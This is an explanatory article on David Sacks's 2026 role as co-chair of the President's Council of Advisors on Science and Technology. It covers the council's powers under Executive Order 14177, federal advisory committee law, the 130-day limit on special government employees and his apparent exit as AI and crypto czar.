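# David Sacks as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

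## The appointment and the people and offices involved

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the president of the United States but cannot make rules. It has up to 24 members, most of whom come from outside government and serve without pay. On 25 March 2026 the White House named the first 13 members of President Trump's current council and said that David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), would co-chair it. Sacks, a technology investor, had joined the White House 14 months earlier as Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency.

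Trump picked Sacks to lead PCAST in December 2024, before taking office, and a January 2025 order gave Sacks's post a co-chair's seat. The co-chairs did not have a council to lead until March 2026. The news that month was therefore probably not a promotion, although it was natural to read it as one because Sacks had already been guiding the administration's AI and crypto policy.

### The announcement of 25 March 2026

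The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* names 13 members, almost all of them current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House said the council could grow to 24 members and promised more appointments "in the near future", along with information about its first meeting, so the full council had evidently not yet met.

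It also gave the council the theme of the opportunities and challenges that emerging technologies bring for American workers. The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "crypto". The White House listed no other titles for the co-chairs, so readers could not tell from the text what else Sacks was doing in government.

Kratsios and Sacks described the job a little differently in social media posts published with the news and quoted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Kratsios repeated the line about workers and added that the council would look at how the country keeps its lead. In the passage quoted, Sacks didn't mention workers and wrote of policy recommendations to make sure that America wins in AI and other advanced technologies. Two social media posts don't support a strong conclusion, and the council's formal remit is wide enough for both subjects.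 However, any expectation of an AI council came from Sacks's post rather than the official text.

### David Sacks and Michael Kratsios

Sacks is a Silicon Valley investor who was born in Cape Town, studied at Stanford and earned a law degree at the University of Chicago. He was chief operating officer of the online payments company PayPal in its early years. In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment*, Trump (2024) counted him among the "PayPal Mafia", PayPal veterans who later started and funded other companies. After PayPal, Sacks founded Yammer, a business software maker that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and in 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests in young companies. Many people know him best from *All-In*, a podcast about technology, markets and politics that he has hosted with three other investors since 2020. One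 of them, David Friedberg, is also among the 13 new members of PCAST.

Kratsios has spent much more of his career in government. He interned for Senator Lindsey Graham, and from 2010 to 2017 he worked at Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm, where his jobs included chief financial officer (Braswell, 2025, *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*). In Trump's first term he ran OSTP in practice until a permanent director arrived, and in March 2019 Trump nominated him as the government's chief technology officer. In that job he led work on the American AI Initiative, which Stanford HAI's *Michael J.K. Kratsios* describes as the country's first AI strategy. He also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Between Trump's two terms, he was managing director of the AI company Scale AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

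On 25 March 2025, a year to the day before the PCAST announcement, the Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP director by 74 votes to 25 (Nextgov, *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office*, 2025). He was still in the job in November 2026, when Donovan disputed his view that science is slowing down and that private companies should play a larger part in it (*What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, 2026).

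### Executive orders, czars and OSTP

An executive order is a written instruction from the president telling executive branch officials to do something or stop doing it. Each order has a number and cites its legal authority, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, and the government prints it in the Federal Register, its official journal. Congress does not vote on executive orders, and a later president can cancel them with another order. PCAST is created by executive order. Trump's Executive Order 14177, issued in January 2025, set up the present council and revoked the order President Biden had signed for his council.

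Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a position that Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) described as newly created. "Czar" is a Washington nickname, with no legal meaning, for an official whom the president puts in charge of one subject that cuts across many agencies. Both titles refer to the same post. The order reserves a co-chair's seat for the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto", and the White House's *Fact Sheet*, issued with the order, gives the same seat to the "A.I. and Crypto Czar".

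The job was advisory and did not need Senate confirmation, as McKenzie (2024) noted at the time in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*. Appointees to such posts serve for as long as the president wants. In June 2026, Moriarty (2026) described Sacks as a former holder of the post in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

OSTP is more firmly established, since Congress created it by law in 1976 and the Senate confirms its director. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020) lists the office's main duties as advising the president on the scientific side of national policy, helping the White House budget office with research spending, and coordinating agencies' research programs. Congress gave it roughly $5.5 million a year between 2014 and 2020, a small budget for such broad duties. Legislators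 often ask its directors to testify, which they can less easily demand of a purely personal adviser to the president.

Kratsios also holds the title of Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Presidents grant this title at their discretion, and the role involves giving them confidential advice. Kelvin Droegemeier, who directed OSTP later in Trump's first term, did not have it. Order 14177 assigns the co-chairs' seats by title, without naming either man. Kratsios has his seat as Assistant to the President, not as OSTP director, and Sacks's came with his post as special adviser.

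### The council's predecessors since 1933

In its March announcement, the White House traced PCAST to the Science Advisory Board that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933 and said that each president since then had established his own version. There is a real tradition of such councils, but it is much less continuous in the history compiled by the Congressional Research Service.

Roosevelt's board did not last. Harry Truman's administration set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, and Dwight Eisenhower replaced it in 1957 with a President's Science Advisory Committee, which Kennedy and Johnson kept. Richard Nixon ended it in 1973 by accepting its members' resignations and appointing no replacements. A successor began under Gerald Ford in 1976, and Jimmy Carter abolished it two years later. Ronald Reagan had a White House Science Council, but it reported to his science adviser rather than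 to him. George H. W. Bush created PCAST under its present name in 1990, and every president since has re-established it in some form.

*Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of PCAST from Rice University, traces it back to Truman's committee and counts every president since as having had a similar body. That count holds only if it includes the short-lived committee Carter inherited and Reagan's lesser council. A new president normally has to start PCAST again, and some have been slow to do so. Trump went 33 months without one in his first term.

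### From the selection to the announcement

Trump moved much faster the second time. His statement of 5 December 2024 was mostly about Sacks's new job as czar, but it added that Sacks would "also lead" the council. Trump had not yet chosen an OSTP director, who, as McKenzie noted, typically chairs or co-chairs PCAST. Later that month he picked Kratsios for both of the titles Kratsios now holds.

On 23 January 2025, his fourth day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14177. The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), divided the leadership Trump had promised Sacks between two co-chairs. E&E News' *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, published the next day, named Sacks and Kratsios as the co-chairs and reported that Lynne Parker, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's first term, would be executive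 director.

The White House announced no members for the next 14 months, although another order continued the council in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Some delay is normal. Biden signed his order in January 2021 and did not announce his full membership until that September. Trump took a long time to sign his first-term order but named seven members the same day. Of these three councils, Trump's second-term council took the longest to go from the order to the first named members.

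In early 2026 the silence drew a complaint from Congress. Rep. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and 24 other House Democrats wrote to the co-chairs on 19 February, in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026). They could find no recent public record of who belonged to PCAST or what it had done. The newest council material they found on OSTP's website dated from 2021, they wrote, and OSTP had not mentioned PCAST once in its own review of the administration's science and technology work in 2025. They asked for a formal report covering four things:

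- the council's current membership;
- its initiatives;
- its projected schedule of meetings;
- anything it had achieved in the past year.

In most of the letter, the signers argue against cuts to science, especially the president's proposal to reduce federal research and development spending by 22 percent. They also ask Sacks and Kratsios to commit to more money for research and science education. As members of the opposition party in a budget fight, the signers had every reason to make an idle council look bad. But the White House's own wording supports their narrower point about the council. In March, it called the 13 people it named the "first members" and had yet to announce a first meeting.

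The signers addressed the letter to "Director Kratsios and Chairman Sacks" five weeks before the announcement that supposedly gave Sacks the chair. The announcement settled the question of membership, at least in part, and included a promise of news about meetings, but nothing about past work. There is no sign that the letter prompted the announcement.

The March announcement confirmed an earlier choice, and Taylor treated it that way, noting that the 2025 order had already previewed the co-chairs' roles. For 14 months, Sacks was co-chair of a council with no announced members and no published work. Whatever he did in AI and crypto policy in that time is hard to credit to PCAST, especially since he had another job with a brief to guide policy.

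Some coverage was misleading or wrong about when the council was established. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, wrote of a "new White House advisory council", which is fair if it means the members but misleading if it means the institution. Hansen, reporting for the trade outlet MeriTalk, knew that the founding order was more than a year old but dated it to the first day of Trump's second term, three days before its actual date of 23 January 2025. Accounts that date the order to March 2026 are wrong by 14 months. That mistake is understandable, because the White House announcement said only that PCAST was "established by Executive Order", without a number or date, directly after a sentence about what Trump had done "today". *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), the White House's standing page about the council,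 gives the order's number as 14177.

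## What the council and its co-chairs can do

Under Executive Order 14177, a co-chair of PCAST can put questions to the council, ask agencies for information and help shape the advice that goes to the president. He cannot make rules or tell agencies what to do. A co-chair's influence therefore depends mostly on whether someone with the authority to act wants the council's advice.

### The terms of Executive Order 14177

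The order's opening statement of purpose names artificial intelligence, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as technologies that could shift the global balance of power. The order mentions crypto only in the title of Sacks's post. The council advises the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy, and supplies technical information for policy on the economy, workers, national security "and other topics". Almost any question about AI would fit within that task, and a question about crypto could fall under the economy, but the order doesn't make either subject the council's main job.

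The council can have up to 24 members, including the two co-chairs, who hold their seats by virtue of their offices. The president fills the other seats from outside the federal government, with one exception. Kratsios may give a seat to the government's chief technology officer because he also directs OSTP. Sacks has no equivalent power. Together, the co-chairs can pick up to two vice chairs from the outside members. Trump named 13 outside members in March 2026, which left him nine seats to fill.

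The council must "meet regularly" and gather ideas from researchers, companies, universities, national laboratories, nonprofits and state, local and tribal governments. The order sets no number of meetings or reports. It gives PCAST two standing assignments under older laws, as the advisory panel on federal computing research (a 1991 act) and on nanotechnology (a 2003 act). The computing role includes work such as a January 2021 review of the government's networking and information technology research, the newest council document cited in the letter from Foushee (2026) and her colleagues.

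Members are unpaid but can claim travel expenses. The Energy Department provides money and staff, within what Congress has already appropriated. The sums are probably small. The department's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019) for Trump's first-term council estimated costs of $1 million a year, including the equivalent of two full-time staff.

Under the original order, PCAST would have ended after two years, on 23 January 2027. On 29 September 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14354, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (Federal Register, 2025). It keeps PCAST and 21 other committees going until 30 September 2027, which gives the council about eight more months. Trump can extend it again.

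As of August 2026, the editors' notes on Order 14177 in the Federal Register (2025) listed a continuation but no amendments. The March 2026 announcement therefore gave the co-chairs people to work with but no powers beyond those they had held since January 2025.

### Questions, advice and decisions

PCAST has to answer when the president or the co-chairs ask it for facts, analysis or advice, so the co-chairs can start a study without waiting for Trump to ask for one. This is probably their most useful power, because the choice of question strongly affects the answer. The same members will write a different report if asked how to build data centers faster than if asked who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

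The order does not specify whether one co-chair can make a request alone, or what happens if the two disagree. PCAST must also advise the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level group that coordinates science policy across agencies, when that group asks. The order does not require PCAST to answer anyone else. A White House task force agreed in October 2026 to commission a report on AI risk, but PCAST would have to produce it only if the president or the co-chairs requested it.

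The co-chairs can also request information on scientific and technological matters from agency heads, who must provide it if the law allows and the council needs it for its work. If they asked for Commerce Department data on AI chip exports, for example, the department would have to cooperate, but it could not hand over company secrets that a statute protects. The order sets no penalty for refusal. It also preserves agencies' existing legal authority and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so the co-chairs' remedy if an agency refused would be to complain to the president.

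The co-chairs can ask the government to consider members for security clearances when they need to work on classified subjects, but can't grant the clearances themselves. The council, in consultation with the co-chairs, can also set up subcommittees and temporary groups, which can bring in technical advisers and send preliminary findings to the full council.

Giving advice is more collective. The order has no voting rules, but past practice suggests how the council approves reports. According to minutes from PCAST (2025), President Biden's three co-chairs opened a public meeting on 23 April 2024 for members to discuss a report on using AI in scientific research and consider whether to approve it. If the present council works the same way, Sacks and Kratsios can choose the subject and guide the drafting, but the members can still object. They may not do so often, since the president picked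 them all.

The co-chairs and members can advise the government but cannot decide what it does. The 2019 charter from the U.S. Department of Energy described the council's duties as "solely advisory". According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), the law also leaves final decisions on a committee's recommendations to federal officials.

This distinction can be hard to see in practice because a co-chair may also have other federal duties. If Kratsios presses agencies to adopt a PCAST recommendation, he does so as OSTP director. The same applies to anything Sacks does as special adviser, if he still holds that post. Press reports disputed that within a day of the March announcement.

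### Open meetings, records and balance

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House committee found that advisory groups had multiplied without consistent rules. Senators also worried that, without public scrutiny, private interests could use such groups to influence officials. The Act generally covers any committee that, like PCAST, is set up by the president or an agency and has at least one member who is not a regular federal employee.

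A committee under the Act needs a charter before it can meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) lists the contents of a charter, including the committee's duties, likely costs, expected number of meetings and end date. The sponsoring agency has to refile the charter every two years.

The council's meetings are normally open to the public. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures*, the government must announce them in the Federal Register beforehand, and interested people may attend or submit statements. The president can waive the notice for national security reasons, and an agency head can close a meeting by giving legal grounds in writing. The public can inspect minutes and other records, except material protected by freedom-of-information law.

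Federal regulations exempt subcommittees from these rules if they report to a parent committee rather than directly to an official, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner. A few PCAST members could therefore draft a report in private and bring it to a public meeting only at the end. Agencies can set stricter rules. The Energy Department did so in 2019 with a charter that required a federal officer to attend subcommittee meetings and opened subcommittee records to the public.

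That officer, whom the agency designates for each committee, has some control over the co-chairs. Under the U.S. Code (2022), a committee can't meet unless the officer has called or approved the meeting and is present, and the officer can end it in the public interest. The officer must also approve the agendas of most committees, but not those of presidential committees such as PCAST. This gives the co-chairs more freedom to decide what the council discusses, although a charter can limit it. In 2019 the officer prepared PCAST's agendas.

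The Act also calls for membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the work the committee has to do. Whether Trump's first 13 choices meet that standard is an obvious question. Taylor counted one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis, and eight among the 15 people who served on Trump's first-term council, which also had two chief executives.

The rule is weak for PCAST, however. An agency that creates a committee at its own discretion must send a plan for balancing the committee's membership to the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees. For a presidential committee, the assessment of balance happens when the president drafts the founding order. Trump's order calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise" and lets him choose them. He could still use the nine open seats to add researchers, or critics of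 the technology industry.

Under Order 14177, the Energy Secretary will perform the president's duties "insofar as" the Act "may apply" to PCAST. That wording is odd given all this, but it is standard, and Biden's order on his council had it too. The likely reason is an old constitutional dispute about how far Congress can regulate the way a president gets advice. By writing "may apply", a president can follow the law without conceding that Congress had the power to impose it. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the Act narrowly, and held that it did not cover the American Bar Association committee that the government consulted about judicial nominees. Three justices would have ruled that applying the Act there was unconstitutional.

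The government has treated PCAST as covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Energy Department set up the 2019 council under the Act, and a 2021 Federal Register notice cited the Act as the reason for announcing a meeting. A government summary of PCAST's *Letter to the President on Future Opportunities for Science and Technology* (2025) calls the council "an independent Federal Advisory Committee". Trump also listed PCAST among the federal advisory committees he was continuing, in an order he described as consistent with the Act. If the White House wanted PCAST to meet routinely in secret, it would have to argue against this record.

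The Act also gives the president a duty that Order 14177 does not delegate to the Energy Secretary. Within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential committee such as PCAST, he or his delegate must tell Congress what he proposes to do about the recommendations, or why he proposes to do nothing. This duty was delegated to OSTP in 2019.

### Outside scientists and White House officials as chairs

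Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, co-chaired his council with Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Trump's council also has co-chairs, but he assigned both positions to holders of White House posts.

| Council | Maximum size | Who chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term (2019) | 17 | The OSTP director alone |
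| Biden | 26, later 32 | The science adviser and two outside scientists |
| Trump, second term | 24 | The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |

FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without ‘ideological agendas’* compared the 2025 order's limit of 24 members with 26 under Biden. Biden had raised his original limit of 26 to 32 in September 2021, according to PCAST's *Documents Reports* page.

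Biden's council was also much more academic than Trump's. A late PCAST roster listed 28 people, including one who had resigned. Of these, 18 were current or retired university staff and six worked for companies. One of the six was Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, whereas Trump chose the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The case for outside chairs is that they have less to lose by telling a president something he doesn't want to hear. A White House adviser who signs an unwelcome report may lose their job, a risk that a tenured professor doesn't face. But officials are close to the people who make decisions, and a report that nobody in the White House asked for can easily go unread.

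Official leadership of the council predates Sacks, since the OSTP director chaired the 2019 council alone. The second chair now belongs to an adviser on two technologies, one of which, AI, is central to the council's stated purpose. Neither Sacks nor Kratsios has worked as a scientist, so any scientific challenge to their views will have to come from the members or the staff.

### The reports on hearing aids and forensic science

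Two reports from President Obama's PCAST show that the quality of advice can have little effect on what happens to it. Eric Lander, a geneticist from outside the government, and John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, co-chaired the council for both reports.

In October 2015 PCAST published *Aging America & Hearing Loss*, a short report on why so few older Americans with hearing loss used hearing aids. The council put much of the blame on price, which averaged more than $2,000 per ear, and on rules that required people to buy through licensed professionals. It recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) create a category of basic hearing aids for mild to moderate age-related loss that adults could buy over the counter.

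The National Academies, which advise the government on science independently of the White House, made a similar recommendation in June 2016. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then sponsored a bill. Congress included its provisions in a larger FDA law that Trump signed in August 2017, though the original recommendation had been made to his Democratic predecessor.

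Congress gave the FDA three years to propose rules, and the agency missed the deadline. In July 2021 Biden ordered his administration to speed up the process. The FDA issued final rules in August 2022, and the new hearing aids went on sale that October, seven years after the PCAST report.

The forensic science report started with a stronger advantage, because Obama had requested it to find out what more scientists could do to make sure that forensic evidence in criminal courts was valid. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, published in September 2016, PCAST examined methods in which an expert compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect. It mainly asked whether researchers had shown in proper trials that examiners could repeatedly get the right answer, and had measured how often they got it wrong.

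DNA analysis of samples from one person passed, as did fingerprint comparison, although PCAST warned that false fingerprint matches were probably more common than jurors assumed. Bite-mark analysis failed badly. The evidence for matching bullets to a particular gun also fell short, because the council found only one suitably designed study. PCAST recommended that the attorney general tell federal prosecutors not to offer expert testimony based on methods that had not passed such tests.

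Loretta Lynch, attorney general under the president who had requested the report, declined to adopt its recommendations on what evidence prosecutors could use. The FBI, whose laboratory carries out many of these comparisons, also criticized the report. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal. The report still had some effect in court, where defense lawyers cited it and some judges limited what firearms examiners could tell juries.

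PCAST's success seems to have depended more on who had to act than on whether the subject was controversial, since hearing-aid makers and many audiologists had plenty to lose from over-the-counter sales. Lynch would have had to restrict her own prosecutors in cases they were trying to win, and nobody with power over her insisted. The FDA had no comparable stake in the old sales rules, and when it was slow, Congress and later Biden could push it. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the argument for hearing aids may also have been easier to make because the benefit to buyers was obvious.

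Sacks can have the council study a subject he cares about, and he may be able to take its recommendations to Trump in person, which Lander could not do as easily from a research institute in Massachusetts. But Obama's request did not persuade his own attorney general, and Congress would still have to pass any new statute a recommendation needs, such as one to override state AI laws.

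## Whether Sacks remained AI and crypto czar

Sacks almost certainly gave up the post of AI and crypto czar in March 2026. On 26 March, the day after the White House announced the co-chairs, he said on Bloomberg Television that he had used up the days he could work as a special government employee. A presidential adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would always be czar, but later reporting and Trump's search for a replacement support Sacks's account. His departure raises a legal question, because Executive Order 14177 gives his seat as co-chair to whoever holds the post he left.

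### How the 130-day limit works

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that the government could get temporary help from experts who earn their living elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code, these employees may be paid or unpaid and may work full-time or intermittently, for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. They face lighter conflict-of-interest rules than regular staff, which allowed Sacks to remain a partner at Craft Ventures while advising the president.

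The limit of 130 days in 365 applies to days worked, not to the length of the appointment, as Bose explained in a Reuters report on Sacks's departure. Someone can therefore hold such a job for a full year by working an average of about two and a half days a week.

Government lawyers count work on any part of a day as a full day, a rule President Kennedy set out in 1963. The Pentagon once asked to add up hours instead, so that eight hours of work spread over several days would count as one day. The Justice Department refused in *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007). Its opinion concerned a separate 60-day limit, but the department noted that the same rule had always applied to the 130 days. A two-hour meeting in California therefore uses as much of an adviser's 130 days as a long day in the White House.

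Trivial work is an exception. In *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees*, Cusick (2007), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, told agencies that they need not count a day on which an unpaid adviser only filled in forms, sent a brief message or did a little reading at home. He gave the example of an advisory committee member who spends five minutes on an email to the chair. But a day with many such messages should count, and so should any day for which the government pays.

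The agency applies the limit in advance by estimating in good faith how many days the person will work over the coming year. According to Cusick, that estimate settles the person's status for the year, even if he works more than 130 days. The agency must then make a new estimate for the following year and consider how much he worked in the previous year.

Going over the limit may still carry some legal risk. According to the Office of Government Ethics, a federal appeals court in a 1994 case treated a Reserve officer who had served beyond 130 days as a regular officer, unless one of the law's exceptions applied. That exposed him to a criminal law on taking private pay for representing others before the government. Cusick's later guidance would probably help an adviser whose agency had made an honest estimate.

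### The questions from Congress

Sacks started work on or around 20 January 2025. On 17 September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues asked him in a letter whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked only business days. By the date of the letter, 167 business days had passed.

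Those dates assume the fastest possible pace. At two and a half days a week, Sacks would have used only about 86 days by then. Craft Ventures had said that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the lawmakers had no count that contradicted this. They cited a report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

They asked for his personnel form, a list of every day he had worked and the name of whoever was monitoring the total. They also asked whether he had held meetings or answered emails for the White House while in Silicon Valley. That was probably their best question, because time away from Washington lowers his count of days only if he mostly stops working for the government. The White House had said that Sacks counted the days on which he did work as czar. That is roughly the right test, but outsiders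 could not check how he applied it.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 1 October. Neither Sacks nor the White House immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Newsio's *Sen. Warren presses Trump AI and crypto czar Sacks* (2025). A day after the letter, The Shib Daily's *US Crypto Czar David Sacks Denies Exceeding Job Limit Amid Warren Probe* (2025) carried a reply from his spokesperson, who said that Sacks tracked his days carefully and split his time between the two places. The reply did not include the list the lawmakers had requested.

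### Why the limit does not fully explain his departure

In March 2026, Sacks explained to Bloomberg that he had been given 130 days "in the first year of the Trump administration" and that "We've now used up that time". This explanation is difficult to reconcile with his time in the job, which was about 430 days, well over one 365-day period.

If the White House counted in years from Sacks's first day, his first year ended on 19 January 2026 and a second allowance of 130 days began the next day. He could not have used up that allowance by 26 March, because only 66 days had passed, including weekends.

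The statute's phrase "any period" of 365 days could also mean a moving window, in which the White House counts the days worked in the year before any given date. Old days would then drop out of the count as new ones were added. Someone working a steady two and a half days a week could continue indefinitely, while someone who had worked more than that would need a break before returning.

One possible explanation for his statement is that Sacks treated the 130 days as an allowance for the whole job and spread them over 14 months, at about two days a week, although the law did not require him to stop when they ran out. Or he may have worked so much in his first year that the White House could no longer predict in good faith that he would stay under 130 days in his second. This second explanation would fit Cusick's guidance, but it is a guess without a public count of his workdays.

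Sacks may also have been ready to leave, or someone may have wanted him to, and the limit was a convenient reason. Bankless' *Clock Expires on David Sacks as Trump's AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) called the exact reasoning a mystery, since nothing prevented the White House from extending his role or reappointing him. Bose noted that Sacks had called earlier in March for the United States to get out of the Iran war, which was unusual for a prominent figure in the administration, but did not link the remark to his exit.

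The White House could also have made him a regular employee, with no limit on the number of days he could work. He would then have faced stricter ethics rules, a serious drawback for an active investor. So the limit probably did matter, but mainly because he wanted to keep his private business.

### The conflicting accounts of March 2026

The claim that Sacks would keep his duties as czar while taking on a broader portfolio comes from Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, which cited an unnamed senior adviser to the president. The adviser's own words, "David will always be his crypto and AI czar", were less definite. The adviser then contrasted this with what the new role would let Sacks do for "the admin more broadly".

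"Always" is an odd word for a temporary job with a limit on days. It sounds more like a tribute to Sacks's relationship with Trump than a description of his employment, and the claim that he would keep his duties seems to be the outlet's interpretation. The same article misdated the order creating PCAST to that week, so it is not a strong source on formal matters. Sacks also gave Fox Business a comment, but he talked about keeping up the pace on technology policy and did not mention his title.

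His Bloomberg interview on 26 March, however, suggested that he was no longer czar. In the remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*, he used the past tense for his role as a special government employee. He also said that he could make recommendations on more than AI as co-chair of PCAST, and that "this is how I'll be involved moving forward". He did not explicitly say that he had left the czar role, but it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Bose reported that he was stepping down.

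An unnamed administration official then confirmed it to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks would no longer serve in the post and had not worked his 130 days consecutively. The two anonymous sources roughly cancel out, and Sacks's on-the-record account of his own job should count for more than either.

Some of the confusion came from imprecise job titles. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026), a report on the same interview, still called him a "White House adviser", which could describe a co-chair of a presidential council as easily as a czar. Although he was giving up the czar post, Sacks also said that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework, which the White House had released the week before.

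### How later sources described him

By April, Sacks was commonly described as the former czar. *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), from AERA, an association of education researchers, said that he "most recently served as" czar. In June, Fox Business, the source of the earlier claim that he was staying, called him the "ex-White House 'AI czar'" in the headline of Moriarty's report. In July, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) listed him as a former czar who had resigned in March. The project is a campaign group that is very critical of Sacks, but it had no obvious reason to play down his position.

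The best evidence that Sacks was no longer AI czar came from Trump, who wrote on social media on 19 September 2026 that he would appoint one. *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026), a news report, said that the appointee would be Trump's second AI czar and that Sacks had stepped down in the spring and moved to an external advisory position. Curi (2026) wrote in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that Sacks had been a special government employee in the White House until March. People close to Sacks told Curi that he probably would not take the job again.

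In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, gave Clayton the "AI czar" nickname, previously used for Sacks.

Sacks still had influence. Curi reported that he continued to talk to Trump and argue for light regulation, and CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of a September interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Both descriptions could be true even if he had left the czar role. They also suggest that the adviser quoted by Fox Business was right about Sacks's access to the president, even if the article was wrong about his job.

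### His legal claim to the co-chair's seat

Until March 2026, Sacks had a seat on the council because he was AI and crypto czar. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reprints a January 2026 photo caption that calls him the council's chairman.

Sacks may still have been special adviser on 25 March. If so, the announcement matched the order when it came out. A day later he said his time in that role had ended. On a plain reading of the order, he lost his right to the seat in the same week that the council finally got its other members.

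Sacks may have kept the formal title and given up only the work. The order sets no minimum workload for the special adviser, and an unpaid adviser who did very little would use up few days. One source appears to support this. In *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, written for a federation of biology societies two weeks after the announcement, Zeitzer (2026) gave Sacks's title as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. However, Zeitzer introduced the titles with the words "Per the Executive Order", so they probably came from the January 2025 text rather than new information about Sacks. PYMNTS, by contrast, reported that he had left his role as special advisor, using the formal title and not just the nickname. A retained title is also hard to reconcile with Curi's account, in which Sacks left the White House.

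An amendment to Order 14177 would be a simpler explanation. President Biden formally amended the order on his own council in September 2023. But as of August 2026 the Federal Register listed no amendment to Order 14177. The White House issued a new AI order on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but that was too late to explain how Sacks kept his seat in the spring.

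The most likely remaining explanation is that Trump wanted Sacks as co-chair and nobody adjusted the paperwork. The White House announcement slightly supports this, since it named Sacks as co-chair without mentioning the post that was supposed to entitle him to the seat. Trump wrote the terms of the order and can change them at any time, so his officials have little reason to object.

If Sacks no longer has a federal job, the order allows Trump to give him one of the seats for outside members. But an outside member cannot rank above vice chair.

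In practice this may not matter much. If an agency refused to give Sacks information because it doubted that he was a co-chair, Kratsios, whose claim to the other seat is not in doubt, could send the same request. It could matter more if the two men disagreed, or if Trump gave someone else the formal title of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The text would then make that person co-chair in place of Sacks. Reporters call Clayton the AI czar, but that alone does not give him the seat.

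Sacks's present employment status is also unclear. Members of federal advisory committees are often special government employees, and several of Cusick's examples are about them. Sacks could therefore have left one such position and taken up another with a much lighter workload. This is possible even though PCAST members are unpaid, because the statute covers unpaid work too. Press descriptions of him as an external adviser suggest that he is no longer on the White House staff, but they do not show which ethics rules apply to him. The White House could settle the question by releasing an up-to-date personnel form of the kind that Warren and her colleagues requested in 2025.

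### Why a court is unlikely to settle it

The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a critic who thinks Sacks's position as co-chair conflicts with its text cannot sue on that basis alone.

A plaintiff would need to rely on some other law and show that Sacks's position had harmed them, which is difficult when the council only gives advice. A lawsuit under the Federal Advisory Committee Act would be about how the council works and who sits on it, not whether Sacks holds the right title. A company might have a better case if an agency handed over the company's confidential data at his request. Even then, the company would rely on the statute protecting the data, and the judge might never need to decide who the co-chairs are.

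Trump could also make any such case pointless with a one-sentence amendment naming Sacks as co-chair. Congress can ask about his status, as Warren and her colleagues asked about the number of days he worked, but it would need the White House's cooperation or a subpoena to get the records.

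## How his duties in AI and crypto policy changed

As co-chair, Sacks could advise on a wider range of subjects, but the post did not restore the authority he had as AI and crypto czar. As special adviser, he had formal roles in writing the national AI plan, drafting a federal AI law and running the president's working group on crypto. A co-chair of PCAST has none of those duties. Sacks kept his access to Trump after March 2026, and in October he joined a new White House task force on AI, which four other officials lead.

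### Whether the post widened his role

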